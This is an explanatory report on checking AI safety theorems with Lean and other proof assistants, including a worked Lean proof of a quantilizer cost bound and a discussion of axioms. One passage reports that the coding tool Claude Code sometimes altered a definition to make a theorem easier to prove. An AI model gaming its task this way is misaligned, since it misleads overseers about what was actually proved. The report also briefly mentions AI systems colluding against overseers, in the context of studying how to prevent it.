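# Checking AI safety theory by machine: proofs in Lean and other proof assistants

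## What a proof assistant is, and why AI safety theory would use one

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a proof. People or AI systems write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians and computer scientists have used proof assistants for decades, mostly for pure mathematics and for checking that hardware and software are correct. Since about 2015, a few researchers have also used them on theorems from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and from the theory that AI safety draws on.

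An ordinary written proof succeeds when specialists find it convincing, so its author can leave out what they can fill in themselves, such as a routine calculation or a case much like the last one. In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program with no knowledge of the subject can check that it does. As Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, the notes of a lecture at MIT, the program does not accept the proof until its author has dealt with even the side conditions that a mathematician would skip on paper.

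Formalisation means rewriting an informal definition, statement or proof in the language of a proof assistant. It involves choices even when the theorem is familiar. Euclid's theorem is usually stated as "there are infinitely many primes". The version on the website of Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops the proof assistant Lean, is `∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p`, which means that for any natural number n, there is a prime p at least as large as n. A mathematician sees at once that the two are equivalent, but the program checks only the second. With a theorem about AI agents and human judges, the prose and the code can much more easily differ in meaning.

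Autoformalisation is formalisation done by an AI system. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, points out that a proof written by a chatbot in ordinary prose comes with no guarantee. If a proof assistant has accepted the proof, the guarantee is very strong, but Naskręcki warns that "a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem", because the guarantee covers only the theorem as written in the code.

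### Lean, Mathlib and the other systems

Mathematicians now use Lean more than any other proof assistant for new work. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The current version, Lean 4, dates from September 2023. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program and a proof about it can sit in one file. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), a set of slides by a mathematician at Bonn, distinguishes Lean from LaTeX, which typesets mathematics without checking it, and from Mathematica, which carries out computations but isn't used to build proofs. Lean is also not an AI, although people build AI systems that write Lean.

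Hardly anyone starts a formalisation from scratch. Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-reviewed mathematics, held 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions in August 2026 by Rothgang's count, many of them automatically generated. It had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers. Freer and Subramanian had counted 266,437 theorems at the end of March, so the library grew by more than 18,000 in about five months. Its coverage follows the interests of the mathematicians who build it, which affects what is easy to formalise. It includes linear algebra and probability, but the pseudonymous lunatic at large found game theory "almost completely absent" in *lunatic at large's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

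Four other proof assistants matter for the theory of AI safety and its surroundings:

- Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge in the 1980s, has a large online archive of proofs that includes older results on voting and utility.
- HOL4 belongs to a family of systems built on higher-order logic, and was the setting for the earliest of the AI safety work described below.
- HOL Light is a deliberately small relative of HOL4, in which Thomas Hales and collaborators did most of their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, completed in 2014.
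- Rocq, formerly Coq, comes from the French research institute Inria. Georges Gonthier used it for the four colour theorem in 2005 and, with a team, for the odd order theorem in 2012.

### Three activities under one name

"Formal verification" can mean checking a theorem, proving that a program meets its specification, or proving something about a trained neural network. Results in one of these areas carry over to the others less than the shared name suggests.

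Program verification means proving that software meets a specification, a precise description of what the software should do. In *Lean*, a talk given in March 2026, de Moura reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Amazon applies the same approach to Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, and Freer and Subramanian credit the Lean model of Cedar with exposing four bugs that testing had missed. The weak point is the specification. A reply in the forum thread *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?* noted that even experienced practitioners sometimes get it wrong, and a proof that a program meets a wrong specification does not help much.

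The word "safety" can mislead readers who come to this field from AI. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), a paper on how networked computers agree on an order of events, uses an AI agent to prove "safety" properties in Lean. Safety there is a technical term, unrelated to AI safety, which means that some bad event never happens, such as two machines executing conflicting commands in opposite orders.

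The behaviour of a trained network, by contrast, depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than written to a specification. The properties that researchers prove about networks therefore tend to be narrow, for instance that changing a given image by less than a certain amount will not change the label the network assigns. TorchLean, released in May 2026, connects Lean to PyTorch, which many researchers use to build networks.

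This report is about checking theorems. A theorem about a debate between two AI systems concerns a mathematical model of the debaters and a judge. It doesn't cover the software a company would use to run the debate or the networks that would do the debating, so both would need separate work even after a perfect check of the theorem. Some cases fall on the border between checking theorems and checking software. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), for example, presents a classic learning algorithm as a program that runs, with a proof that the program is correct.

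### Which parts of AI safety consist of theorems

Most AI safety research is experimental. People test models and build tools to monitor them. Theorems make up a smaller part, and most fall into four areas.

One part of AI safety theory is the design of oversight protocols, procedures by which people could supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. In debate, the best-studied proposal, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat debate as a problem in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much computation a task needs. They ask for which classes of problem a protocol can guarantee a correct judgement when the debaters and the judge all have limited computing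 power.

A second body of results comes from decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and game theory, which studies what happens when several agents choose at once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. This matters for safety because many oversight schemes use one AI system to check another, and they fail if the two collude against the people in charge.

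Reasoning about an AI system involves self-reference when the reasoner is a similar system, such as one about to build an improved successor. Theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb are an obstacle to simply trusting whatever the successor proves, because they imply that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

Finally, learning theory studies what training on data can be relied on to produce. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, analyse a simplified relative of neural networks. They prove that, under their assumptions, training does not settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. They checked their two main theorems in Lean.

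People who know both formal methods and AI have disagreed about how much such work can achieve. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), presented at a conference on beneficial AI, argued that proofs about AI were premature, except for reasoning about self-reference, because nobody could yet write the specifications. The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It suggests, as a "hot take", that most of what people care about, including love, has a structure that mathematics could express, and that many oversight problems would then reduce to asking the right question. The work in the four areas above doesn't depend on that claim, because each area already has a mathematical model, which gives a proof assistant something definite to check. The 2017 objection applies more strongly to the next step, from the model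 to a real AI system.

### Reasons for checking them

Few people can referee this work. A proof about programs that search for proofs about one another needs a reader who knows both logic and game theory and also cares about the application. Much of the literature first appears as preprints and technical reports. Mistakes can therefore survive for some time. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues refuted an example in one of the subject's central papers, published by Andrew Critch and colleagues in 2022.

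The proofs are also long relative to what they prove. Duclaux and colleagues call the self-referential arguments in their field "laborious and error-prone by hand", and expect them to become more complex as the programs and games do. The main proof in Furman and colleagues' paper is long for a different reason. It replaces the original problem with a smaller one, then with a still smaller one, and each replacement has to preserve a list of properties (five, then six) before the decisive argument can begin. A tired referee can easily accept one item on such a list without checking it.

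Another reason to check these proofs is that people might act on the conclusions. An error in a theorem of pure mathematics mostly damages other theorems, but if a company adopted an oversight method partly because of a proof that it works, an error in the proof would affect how the company supervised its systems. Current results are far from being used this way. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a message to Lean users about the debate theorem, Irving (2023) described the paper behind the theorem as "just a baby step". Still, it seems better to develop the habit of checking before anyone relies on the theorems.

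The argument for proof assistants that has gained the most force recently is that AI systems now write many of the proofs, and produce long ones faster than people can read them. Rothgang holds that "AI-generated mathematics is only trustworthy when formalised". With formal checking, people still have to read the definitions and theorem statements, but not the proofs. *Barnacle* (2026), another paper on agreement between networked computers, has about 1,900 lines of Lean definitions and theorem statements for a human to audit, and states that another 2,000 or so lines of AI-generated proof "need no reading". In AI safety, the proof may also be written by the kind of system the theorem is about, and people should not have to trust such a system for a result on how to supervise it.

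Human attention is still needed. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project description on the charitable funding site Manifund, reports that the coding tool Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Furman and colleagues therefore chose the target theorems themselves, had AI models write the Lean code, and then compared the formal statements with the paper. They propose that suitable results in machine learning theory should increasingly come with Lean proofs as supplementary material.

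A checked proof may be one that nobody understands, which is a drawback in a young field, where researchers often want to know why a theorem holds at least as much as whether it does. Freer and Subramanian think this is partly offset because spelling out every step often exposes hidden assumptions or suggests a stronger theorem. That benefit is probably smaller when a machine spells out the steps and no one reads them.

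### From 2015 to 2026

The work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4 there to implement a principle for trusting certain formal proofs, intended for use in self-replacing systems, and described it in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the motive was Fallenstein's worry that theory alone would leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay. The first of the two debate papers is dated 27 November 2023, and Irving announced a Lean 4 proof of its main theorem the same day.

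People wrote those formal proofs by hand, but by 2026 they no longer had to. In May Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Lean FRO's history of Lean. In August, according to the same history, Anthropic announced new results related to the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, along with Lean formalisations. Rothgang's August slides still listed Fermat's Last Theorem as unfinished, but Anthropic completed a formalisation of it in early September, which "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity. Within days OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, with its results in Lean.

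The same happened on a smaller scale in theory closer to AI safety. Furman and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, with Lean code generated by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later, Duclaux and colleagues published what is, to their knowledge, the first machine-checked treatment of open-source game theory in which the programs can search only for proofs of limited length. They chose Lean partly so that AI systems could help look for further proofs.

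## How Lean checks a proof, on a small safety theorem

Lean checks a ten-line proof the same way it checks a million-line one, so a small example can show the whole process. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, published a suitable one, a bound on the harm done by agents called quantilizers.

### The quantilizer bound

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility can do serious damage if its utility function leaves out something people care about. MIRI gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers*, proposes an agent that optimises less hard. The designers choose a base distribution γ, which gives each available action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random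 from the top fraction q of the distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it tends towards choosing the best action with nonzero probability under γ (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

Picking from only a fraction q of the distribution makes the surviving actions more likely, but by a factor of at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now suppose that each action also has a cost c(a), zero or more, which the utility function leaves out. Taylor proved that the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of following the base distribution, whatever the costs are:

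Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (Σ γ(a)·c(a)) / q

Suppose one action is a disaster with base probability 0.01 and cost 100, and every other action costs nothing. Following the base distribution then has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 1/0.1 = 10. The agent reaches that bound if the disaster has a high enough expected utility to fall entirely within the top tenth. Q then gives it probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. An agent that maximised expected utility might choose the disaster every time, at a cost of 100.

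The proof on paper takes one line: multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a), then add up over all the actions. In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem quantilizer_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (γ Q c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a)
    (hQ : ∀ a, Q a ≤ γ a / q) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q := by
  rw [Finset.sum_div]
  apply Finset.sum_le_sum
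  intro a _
  calc Q a * c a ≤ γ a / q * c a := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ a) (hc a)
    _ = γ a * c a / q := by ring
```

The listing has not been compiled, and names in Mathlib sometimes change, so readers should check them in the library's documentation before running it.

The formal statement comes before `:= by`, and the proof comes after it. `A` is the type of actions, and `[Fintype A]` means there are finitely many. `γ`, `Q` and `c` are functions that give each action a real number. Two hypotheses follow, `hc` (no cost is negative) and `hQ` (the limit on `Q`), and the conclusion comes after the last colon. According to Mathlib's documentation, `∑ a` on its own is shorthand for a sum over every element of a finite type.

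The statement covers any policy that satisfies `hQ`, whether or not a quantilizer produced it, and doesn't mention utility or ranking. Carey proves in a separate lemma that quantilizers satisfy `hQ`, and a full formalisation would have to define the quantilizer and prove that lemma too. The awkward case is an action on the boundary of the top fraction. If the best action has base probability 0.07 and the next best 0.08, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the best one with probability 0.7 and the next best with the remaining 0.3, although `hQ` would allow the next best up to 0.8.

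### Propositions as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages every value has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a proposition as a type whose values are its proofs. A false proposition therefore has no values. In Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, `t : p` means that t is a proof of p. A term is any expression that stands for a value, so a proof is a term too.

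An implication from `p` to `q` is the type of functions that turn any proof of `p` into a proof of `q`. The textbook's first example is `p → q → p`. Its proof is a function that takes a proof of `p` and a proof of `q` and returns the proof of `p`. Statements about every member of a type work the same way. The hypothesis `hc` is a function that takes an action `a` and returns a proof that the cost of `a` is not negative, so the proof above can use `hc a` as a fact about one action.

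The theorem `quantilizer_bound` is a function. To use it for the disaster example, an author would supply γ, Q, the costs, the number 0.1, a proof that no cost is negative and a proof that Q stays within its limit. The function would return a proof of the inequality. An author who lacks either proof can't use the theorem to prove the inequality.

Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. It turns proof checking into type checking, which compilers do routinely. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. A later theorem can use the bound but cannot depend on how someone proved it, so a clumsy AI-written proof works as well as an elegant one.

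### Tactics

Terms are tedious to write by hand for anything longer than a toy example, so people mostly use tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. The word `by` starts a tactic proof. Lean then displays the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and updates it after each command.

| Command | Goal after the command |
|---|---|
| (start) | `∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q` |
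| `rw [Finset.sum_div]` | `∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ ∑ a, γ a * c a / q` |
| `apply Finset.sum_le_sum` | the same inequality for each action separately |
| `intro a _` | `Q a * c a ≤ γ a * c a / q`, for one arbitrary action |
| `calc` and its two lines | none |

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* describes the tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", as find-and-replace. It uses an equation, here the library theorem that dividing a sum by a number gives the same result as dividing each term and then adding. `apply` works backwards from the goal. By `Finset.sum_le_sum`, one sum is at most another if each term is at most the corresponding term, so it is enough to compare the terms. `intro` picks an arbitrary action and calls it `a`. The underscore discards the fact that `a` belongs to the set of actions in the sum, which the proof doesn't need.

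The `calc` block then joins an inequality to an equation. The inequality is `hQ` with both sides multiplied by the cost. The equation only moves the division by q to the end, and the tactic `ring`, which handles identities of ordinary algebra, proves it automatically.

An author who doesn't yet know how to prove something can write `sorry` in place of the proof and carry on. `sorry` closes any goal, even 2 = 3, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) shows. But Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, which are the statements it takes without proof. If the proof relies on `sorry` anywhere, the list includes `sorryAx`, and the theorem remains unproved.

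### From source text to the kernel

Lean handles a file one command at a time. According to its reference manual, Lean parses the text of a theorem into a tree, elaborates the tree into a term, and passes the term to the kernel, the small program that does the final check.

During elaboration, Lean's elaborator fills in details the author left out, such as that `≤` in this theorem is the ordering of the real numbers, and runs the tactics. It produces a term in a core language that is much simpler than the one people write in, with every detail explicit. For example, the single word `ring` becomes a chain of elementary algebraic laws, each applied to particular expressions.

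The kernel works out the type of the finished term from the types of its parts. In the `calc` block, `hQ a` has type `Q a ≤ γ a / q`, and `hc a` has type `0 ≤ c a`. The library theorem `mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right` takes a proof that x ≤ y and a proof that 0 ≤ z, and returns a proof that x·z ≤ y·z. Applied to `hQ a` and `hc a`, it gives a term of type `Q a * c a ≤ γ a / q * c a`, which is the inequality on that line. The kernel continues outward until it has a type for the whole term, then compares that type with the statement the author wrote.

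ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this comparison "where the rubber meets the road". The two types don't have to be written identically, because the kernel can unfold definitions and calculate. LambdaClass gives the example of `1 + 1 = 2`, which Lean accepts with the one-word proof `rfl` because both sides compute to the same number.

### Why a faulty tactic cannot prove a false theorem

The kernel's check doesn't depend on where the term came from. Suppose a bug in `ring` made it treat γ(a)/q · c(a) as equal to γ(a) · c(a) · q. `ring` would still have to produce a term whose type is that equation. No series of valid steps leads to a false equation, so at least one step would have the wrong type, and the kernel would reject the term rather than accept a false theorem.

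A careless author may misremember a library theorem, and a language model may invent one. Text with such a mistake usually fails to elaborate, and if it does produce a term, the kernel still has to accept it. Users therefore don't need to trust tactics at all, as ammkrn notes, and programmers can make them as complicated as they like. Computer scientists call this property the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a proof, one has to trust only a small checker, not the software that searched for the proof. Lean's kernel can be small because the elaborator does the difficult parts first, such as working out missing arguments and translating recursive definitions into a form that guarantees they terminate.

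This argument is about mistakes in proofs, and it has limits. The kernel could contain a fault, although according to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a checker for Lean, nobody reported one that threatened soundness in the release history of Lean 3. An author could add a false axiom. Someone could also write code designed to mislead the user or get around the checks, and Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category as a precaution. The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem is worth proving or whether anything satisfies its hypotheses.

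### What formalising the bound reveals

Writing the proof in Lean shows which hypotheses it uses. On paper, it is easy to overlook the requirement that costs are nonnegative, because the word "cost" already suggests it. In Lean, the lemma `mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right` requires a proof of `0 ≤ c a`, which only the hypothesis `hc` provides.

The theorem is false without `hc`. Take two actions with γ = (0.5, 0.5), q = 0.5 and costs c = (−1, 0), and let Q = (0, 1), so that the agent always takes the second action. The limit on Q holds, because γ(a)/q is 1 for both actions. Q's expected cost is 0, while the base distribution's is −0.5, which becomes −1 after dividing by q, so the bound would require 0 ≤ −1. A negative cost represents a benefit that nobody wrote into the utility function. The base distribution provides this benefit half the time, by taking the first action, but the agent never does.

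Carey extends Taylor's bound to allow for hidden benefits of limited size. In terms of costs, if no cost is below −b, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, plus b(1/q − 1). This follows from adding b to every cost so that none is negative, applying the original bound, and subtracting b again. In the example, b = 1 and the new bound is −1 + 1 = 0, which equals Q's cost. The extra term grows quickly as q shrinks. With b = 1, it is 9 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 99 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

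Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs have no limit, only the base distribution has any guarantee. An enormous benefit from one common action can balance an enormous cost from another, and any change in their proportions upsets the balance. The forum post *when to use quantilization*, which covers the same results, calls this the apt model for a fully general, autonomous task, because the demonstrated actions could have complex effects far into the future. The theorem's practical value therefore depends heavily on whether the hypothesis `hc` holds.

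The proof doesn't use the assumptions that q is positive or that the probabilities in γ and in Q each sum to 1, though a careful author might well include them. Lean's textbook shows the kind of warning that appears when a proof doesn't refer to a named assumption. The proof also doesn't use the fact that probabilities are not negative, so the bound holds for any weights that satisfy `hQ`. A Lean proof of the version with hidden benefits would need the hypotheses that the probabilities sum to 1, because adding b to every cost raises the expected cost by exactly b only if they do.

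The limit on Q, however, cannot be loosened. If Q(a) were greater than γ(a)/q for even one action, a cost of 1 on that action and 0 on the others would break the bound.

This matters when an agent makes several choices. If it quantilizes each of three independent choices with q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as before. The theorem's type `A` could consist of whole sequences, but `hQ` would then hold only with q = 0.001. MIRI's announcement mentions poor behaviour in repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers.

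A trained system may also fail to satisfy `hQ` because it only approximates a quantilizer. Carey raised this problem before testing quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that an agent could exploit. On all three, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the reward. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments are small, but they suggest that the bound does not predict well where the method will help.

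### Division by zero

The formal statement divides by `q` without a hypothesis that `q` is nonzero. Most mathematicians would call γ(a)/0 undefined, but real division in Lean takes any two real numbers and returns a real number, so it must have a value when the divisor is zero. Mathlib sets that value to 0.

Wayne points out in *divide by zero* that this definition doesn't lead to contradictions and that many proof assistants use it. Laws that need a non-zero divisor include that as a hypothesis. For example, an author can use the law that dividing a number by b and then multiplying by b gives back the original number only after proving that b is not zero, so nobody can use it to show that 1 = 0.

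Other laws hold for every divisor under the convention, so they don't need the hypothesis. Mathlib's documentation lists `Finset.sum_div` with no condition on the divisor, since both sides are 0 when the divisor is 0. The same is true of the equation that `ring` proves in the last line of the quantilizer proof, so the proof doesn't need to treat q = 0 separately.

Lean could instead demand a proof that the divisor is not zero every time someone writes a fraction, but formulas would then fill up with small proofs. Some logicians have proposed a third truth value for statements that contain undefined expressions. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that this would mean giving up classical logic for little benefit. A reply in *Division and Mod by 0*, a thread on the Rocq forum, argues that the convention doesn't weaken theorems. Lean's division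 agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined, so a theorem about Lean's division covers every case of ordinary division, plus some extra ones.

The extra cases are harmless for the quantilizer bound. If q is 0, `hQ` requires Q(a) ≤ 0 for every action, which no probability distribution satisfies. No distribution satisfies `hQ` when q is negative either. The case q = 0 therefore doesn't show that a pure maximiser, the limit of a quantilizer as q shrinks, has no hidden cost. A maximiser that always chooses the disaster has Q(a) = 1 for that action, which violates `hQ`, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

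A small change of wording can make the convention dangerous, however. Suppose a policy is defined as safe, for a given cost function, when its expected cost divided by the base distribution's expected cost is at most 1/q. Suppose also that the disaster costs 100, every other action costs 0, and the base distribution never takes the disaster, so its expected cost is 0. A policy that always chooses the disaster then has a ratio of 100/0, which is 0 in Lean, so Lean would accept a proof that the policy is safe. The definition can avoid this problem by using multiplication, requiring q times the policy's expected cost to be at most the base distribution's expected cost. For q = 0.1, the policy would fail because 10 is not at most 0.

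## Axioms and hypotheses: what a checked proof still assumes

The formal statement of the quantilizer bound has two assumptions, `hc` and `hQ`. The proof also depends on axioms, which don't appear in the statement. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, and any later proof can use it. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. A reader therefore has to know which axioms a proof used and why they are believable.

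### Lean's three standard axioms

Most mathematics in Lean uses three axioms that come with the system: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

Propositional extensionality, or `propext`, is the statement `(a ↔ b) → a = b`. It makes two propositions equal if they imply each other, so one can replace the other anywhere. For example, if no action has a negative cost, then "the cost is at most 0" and "the cost is exactly 0" imply each other for each action, and `propext` makes them the same proposition. This matters for sets because Lean represents a set as a function that takes an element and returns the proposition that the element belongs to the set. The set of actions costing at most 0 and the set of actions costing exactly 0 are therefore functions that agree on every action. Proving that the two sets are equal also requires function extensionality, the principle that functions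 with equal outputs on every input are equal, which Lean derives from the next axiom.

`Quot.sound` is an axiom about quotients, which mathematicians use to treat related objects as one. An example in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* relates two whole numbers if they leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The numbers 4 and 11 are related in this way, and `Quot.sound` turns a proof that they are related into a proof that their classes are equal. The rest of Lean's quotient machinery is much weaker, since it would work just as well if the "quotient" were the original type with nothing merged. Mathlib builds the real numbers as a quotient of sequences of fractions, so every theorem in this report about real-valued costs or probabilities relies on this axiom.

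`Classical.choice` has the form `Nonempty α → α`. Given only a proof that a type has at least one element, it returns an element. It can be used, for example, to define an agent that takes a best action for every utility function on a finite set of actions. A best action always exists, but several may tie, and the definition has no rule for breaking ties. Choice supplies a function that picks one for each utility function. The axiom gives no method for finding the element, so Lean can't compile such a function and requires its author to mark it `noncomputable`.

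Together the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition p is either true or false. This result is known as Diaconescu's theorem. Let U be the set of propositions x such that x is `True` or p holds, and let V be the set of propositions x such that x is `False` or p holds. Neither set is empty, so choice gives an element u of U and an element v of V. By the definitions of the sets, either p holds, or u is `True` and v is `False`. In the second case, u and v differ. But if p held, U and V would both contain every proposition, so they would be the same set by extensionality, and choice would give the same element for both. So in the second case p is false.

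### How strong the system is

Mathematicians usually take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their foundation. Mario Carneiro, who later wrote the checker Lean4Lean, compared Lean with it in a 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. Carneiro showed that Lean with its three axioms is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the assumption, for each whole number n, that n inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual ways of building sets. ZFC cannot prove that any exist, but most set theorists are comfortable with them. Lean needs them because its types come in an endless hierarchy of universes, each containing the ones below, and Carneiro's model uses inaccessible cardinals to make room for the universes. (Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL4 also assumed a large cardinal, for a different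 reason.)

Benjamin Werner had earlier proved the converse for a closely related system, so the two theories are equiconsistent, meaning that if either one is free of contradiction, so is the other. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that this is weaker than it sounds. A consistent system can still prove false theorems. For example, adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC gives a theory that is equiconsistent with ZFC, by a theorem of Gödel's, but proves something that everyone who trusts ZFC believes is false.

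Bresolin and Mamino close much of this gap. They show that Lean and the extended set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So if a correctly implemented Lean kernel accepted a proof of the twin prime conjecture, a mathematician who accepts the set theory would have to accept the conjecture. The language can express the quantilizer bound, since a set of whole numbers can encode a finite list of real numbers, but it cannot express claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. They have formalised the direction from set theory to Lean in Lean itself. They prove the direction from Lean to set theory, which a sceptic about Lean needs, on paper.

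The 2019 proof was about an older version of Lean, and *Lean4Lean* notes that it no longer applies directly because of features added in Lean 4, although later work covers some of them. It is also hard to show that a particular Lean proof could do without inaccessible cardinals, because universes appear throughout the system, as Buzzard (2025) remarked of a planned formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's extra strength doesn't settle every question that ZFC leaves open. For example, the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is also independent of Lean's axioms, according to Carneiro (2024).

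Lean's guide to validating proofs describes a series of increasingly strict checks, ending with several independently written kernels, some of them formally verified. Even then, the guide lists the soundness of Lean's logic as an assumption. More checkers don't help with this, because they all apply the same rules. If the rules allowed a proof of a false statement, a perfect checker would accept it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof that the rules are consistent would have to assume something that Lean itself cannot prove, unless Lean is inconsistent. The reader would then have to trust that assumption instead. This is a minor worry for safety theory, because an inconsistency in Lean's logic would probably undermine a large part of modern mathematics as well.

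### Reading `#print axioms`

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the proof uses, including those used by the lemmas it relies on. For the quantilizer bound, the output should be:

```lean
#print axioms quantilizer_bound
-- 'quantilizer_bound' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

A Lean proof's axiom list is clean if it contains no axioms beyond the standard three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Colboubrani (2025) collected small examples, including a proof of `1 + 1 = 2` that uses no axioms. The Lean manual's proof that "P or false" equals P needs only `propext`, and excluded middle needs all three.

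A longer proof need not rely on more axioms. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland ran `#print axioms` on its five main theorems and got the same three axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland also found that the 15 axioms available to the proof all came from Lean's own core files, so no new ones had been added.

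If `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`, a `sorry` remains somewhere, perhaps many files away. Suppose an author leaves the proof of Carey's lemma, that quantilizers satisfy `hQ`, as a `sorry`, then combines the lemma with `quantilizer_bound` to prove a bound for quantilizers. The final theorem's own text contains no `sorry`, so Lean's editor puts the usual blue double check mark beside it. That mark doesn't reflect gaps in earlier lemmas, but `#print axioms` reveals them.

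A later edit to a lemma can introduce a new axiom unnoticed, so authors can store the expected list of axioms in the file and have Lean report an error if the axioms used no longer match it. Large projects automate the check. In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) asked what safeguards a project on hundreds of thousands of implications between algebraic laws used, and one reply was that code inspects the axioms of every result with a particular tag.

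Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on, but not the theorem's hypotheses. A theorem that begins "if the judge never makes a mistake" can have no unexpected axioms on its list, so a reader needs both the list and the theorem's statement.

### Proofs that trust the compiler

Some proofs consist mainly of calculation. The tactic `decide` runs a procedure that works out whether a statement is true. The kernel then repeats the calculation by its own rules, which can be very slow. `native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. In an example from the manual, it proves that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. An author could also use it to check a property of every position in a large finite game.

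When a proof uses the result of compiled code, the kernel doesn't verify the calculation, so the proof depends on the compiler. It also depends on the libraries, because library code can replace a function with a faster version for compilation without a proof that the two versions agree. If they disagreed on a single input, someone could prove one answer with the kernel and a different one with compiled code, which is a contradiction.

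Up to Lean 4.28, such proofs listed the same two general axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, whether they relied on one small calculation or a thousand large ones. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that the axioms amounted to trusting an unlimited set of compiler extensions, which made the information "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" except for confirming that they were absent.

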